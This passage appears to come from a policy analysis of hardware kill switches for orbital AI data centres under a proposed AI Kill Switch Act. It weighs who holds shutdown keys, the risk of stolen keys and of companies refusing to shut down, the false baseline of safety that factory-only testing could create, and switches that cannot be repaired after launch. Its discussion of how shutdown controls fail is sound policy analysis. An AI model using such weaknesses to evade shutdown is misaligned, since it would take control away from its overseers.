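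Leicht shares this concern. He calls detailed remote oversight "tremendously power-concentrating" and does not want officials to improvise it in a crisis and hand it to "an unconstrained executive". Shared keys would reduce the risk, as would a key that can only cut power, not read data or change what a model says. The AI Kill Switch Act avoids much of the danger by leaving the switch with the company, but then the government has no way to act if the company refuses. Any switch that works against a defiant company also gives outsiders some power they could abuse, so lawmakers have to weigh the risk of abuse against the risk that a company refuses to shut down.

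The shutdown switch would also be a target for attackers. Opponents of the 2010 proposal warned of a single point of failure, and a group key for an orbital constellation would be one. Someone who stole a key that could only stop the computers could waste $19–26 million of computing a day in a one-gigawatt data centre. The damage would be much greater if hospitals, banks or armed forces depended on the data centre. Under the bill, officials are to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and may move services to a backup system. For satellites, that would mean keeping enough spare computing on the ground.

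Thierer also expects companies to do only what the rule requires, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". This is a serious risk for a device that nobody can see after launch, because a company could fit a switch that passed one factory test and never test it again. Supporters reply that no baseline exists today. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. The two views are compatible if the rule requires regular tests in orbit as well as a switch.

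The objection most specific to orbit is that a flawed switch would stay flawed. Operators can correct some software errors from the ground, but a failed part may require a new launch, according to Mondaq. If engineers found a fault in the switches after 4,000 satellites were launched, they would have to choose between running a data centre they might not be able to stop and retiring hardware worth about $40 billion. An operator can limit this risk by launching a small batch first and testing the switches for several months. Finding such a fault in SpaceX's prototypes, due in early 2027, would cost less than finding it after a full deployment.
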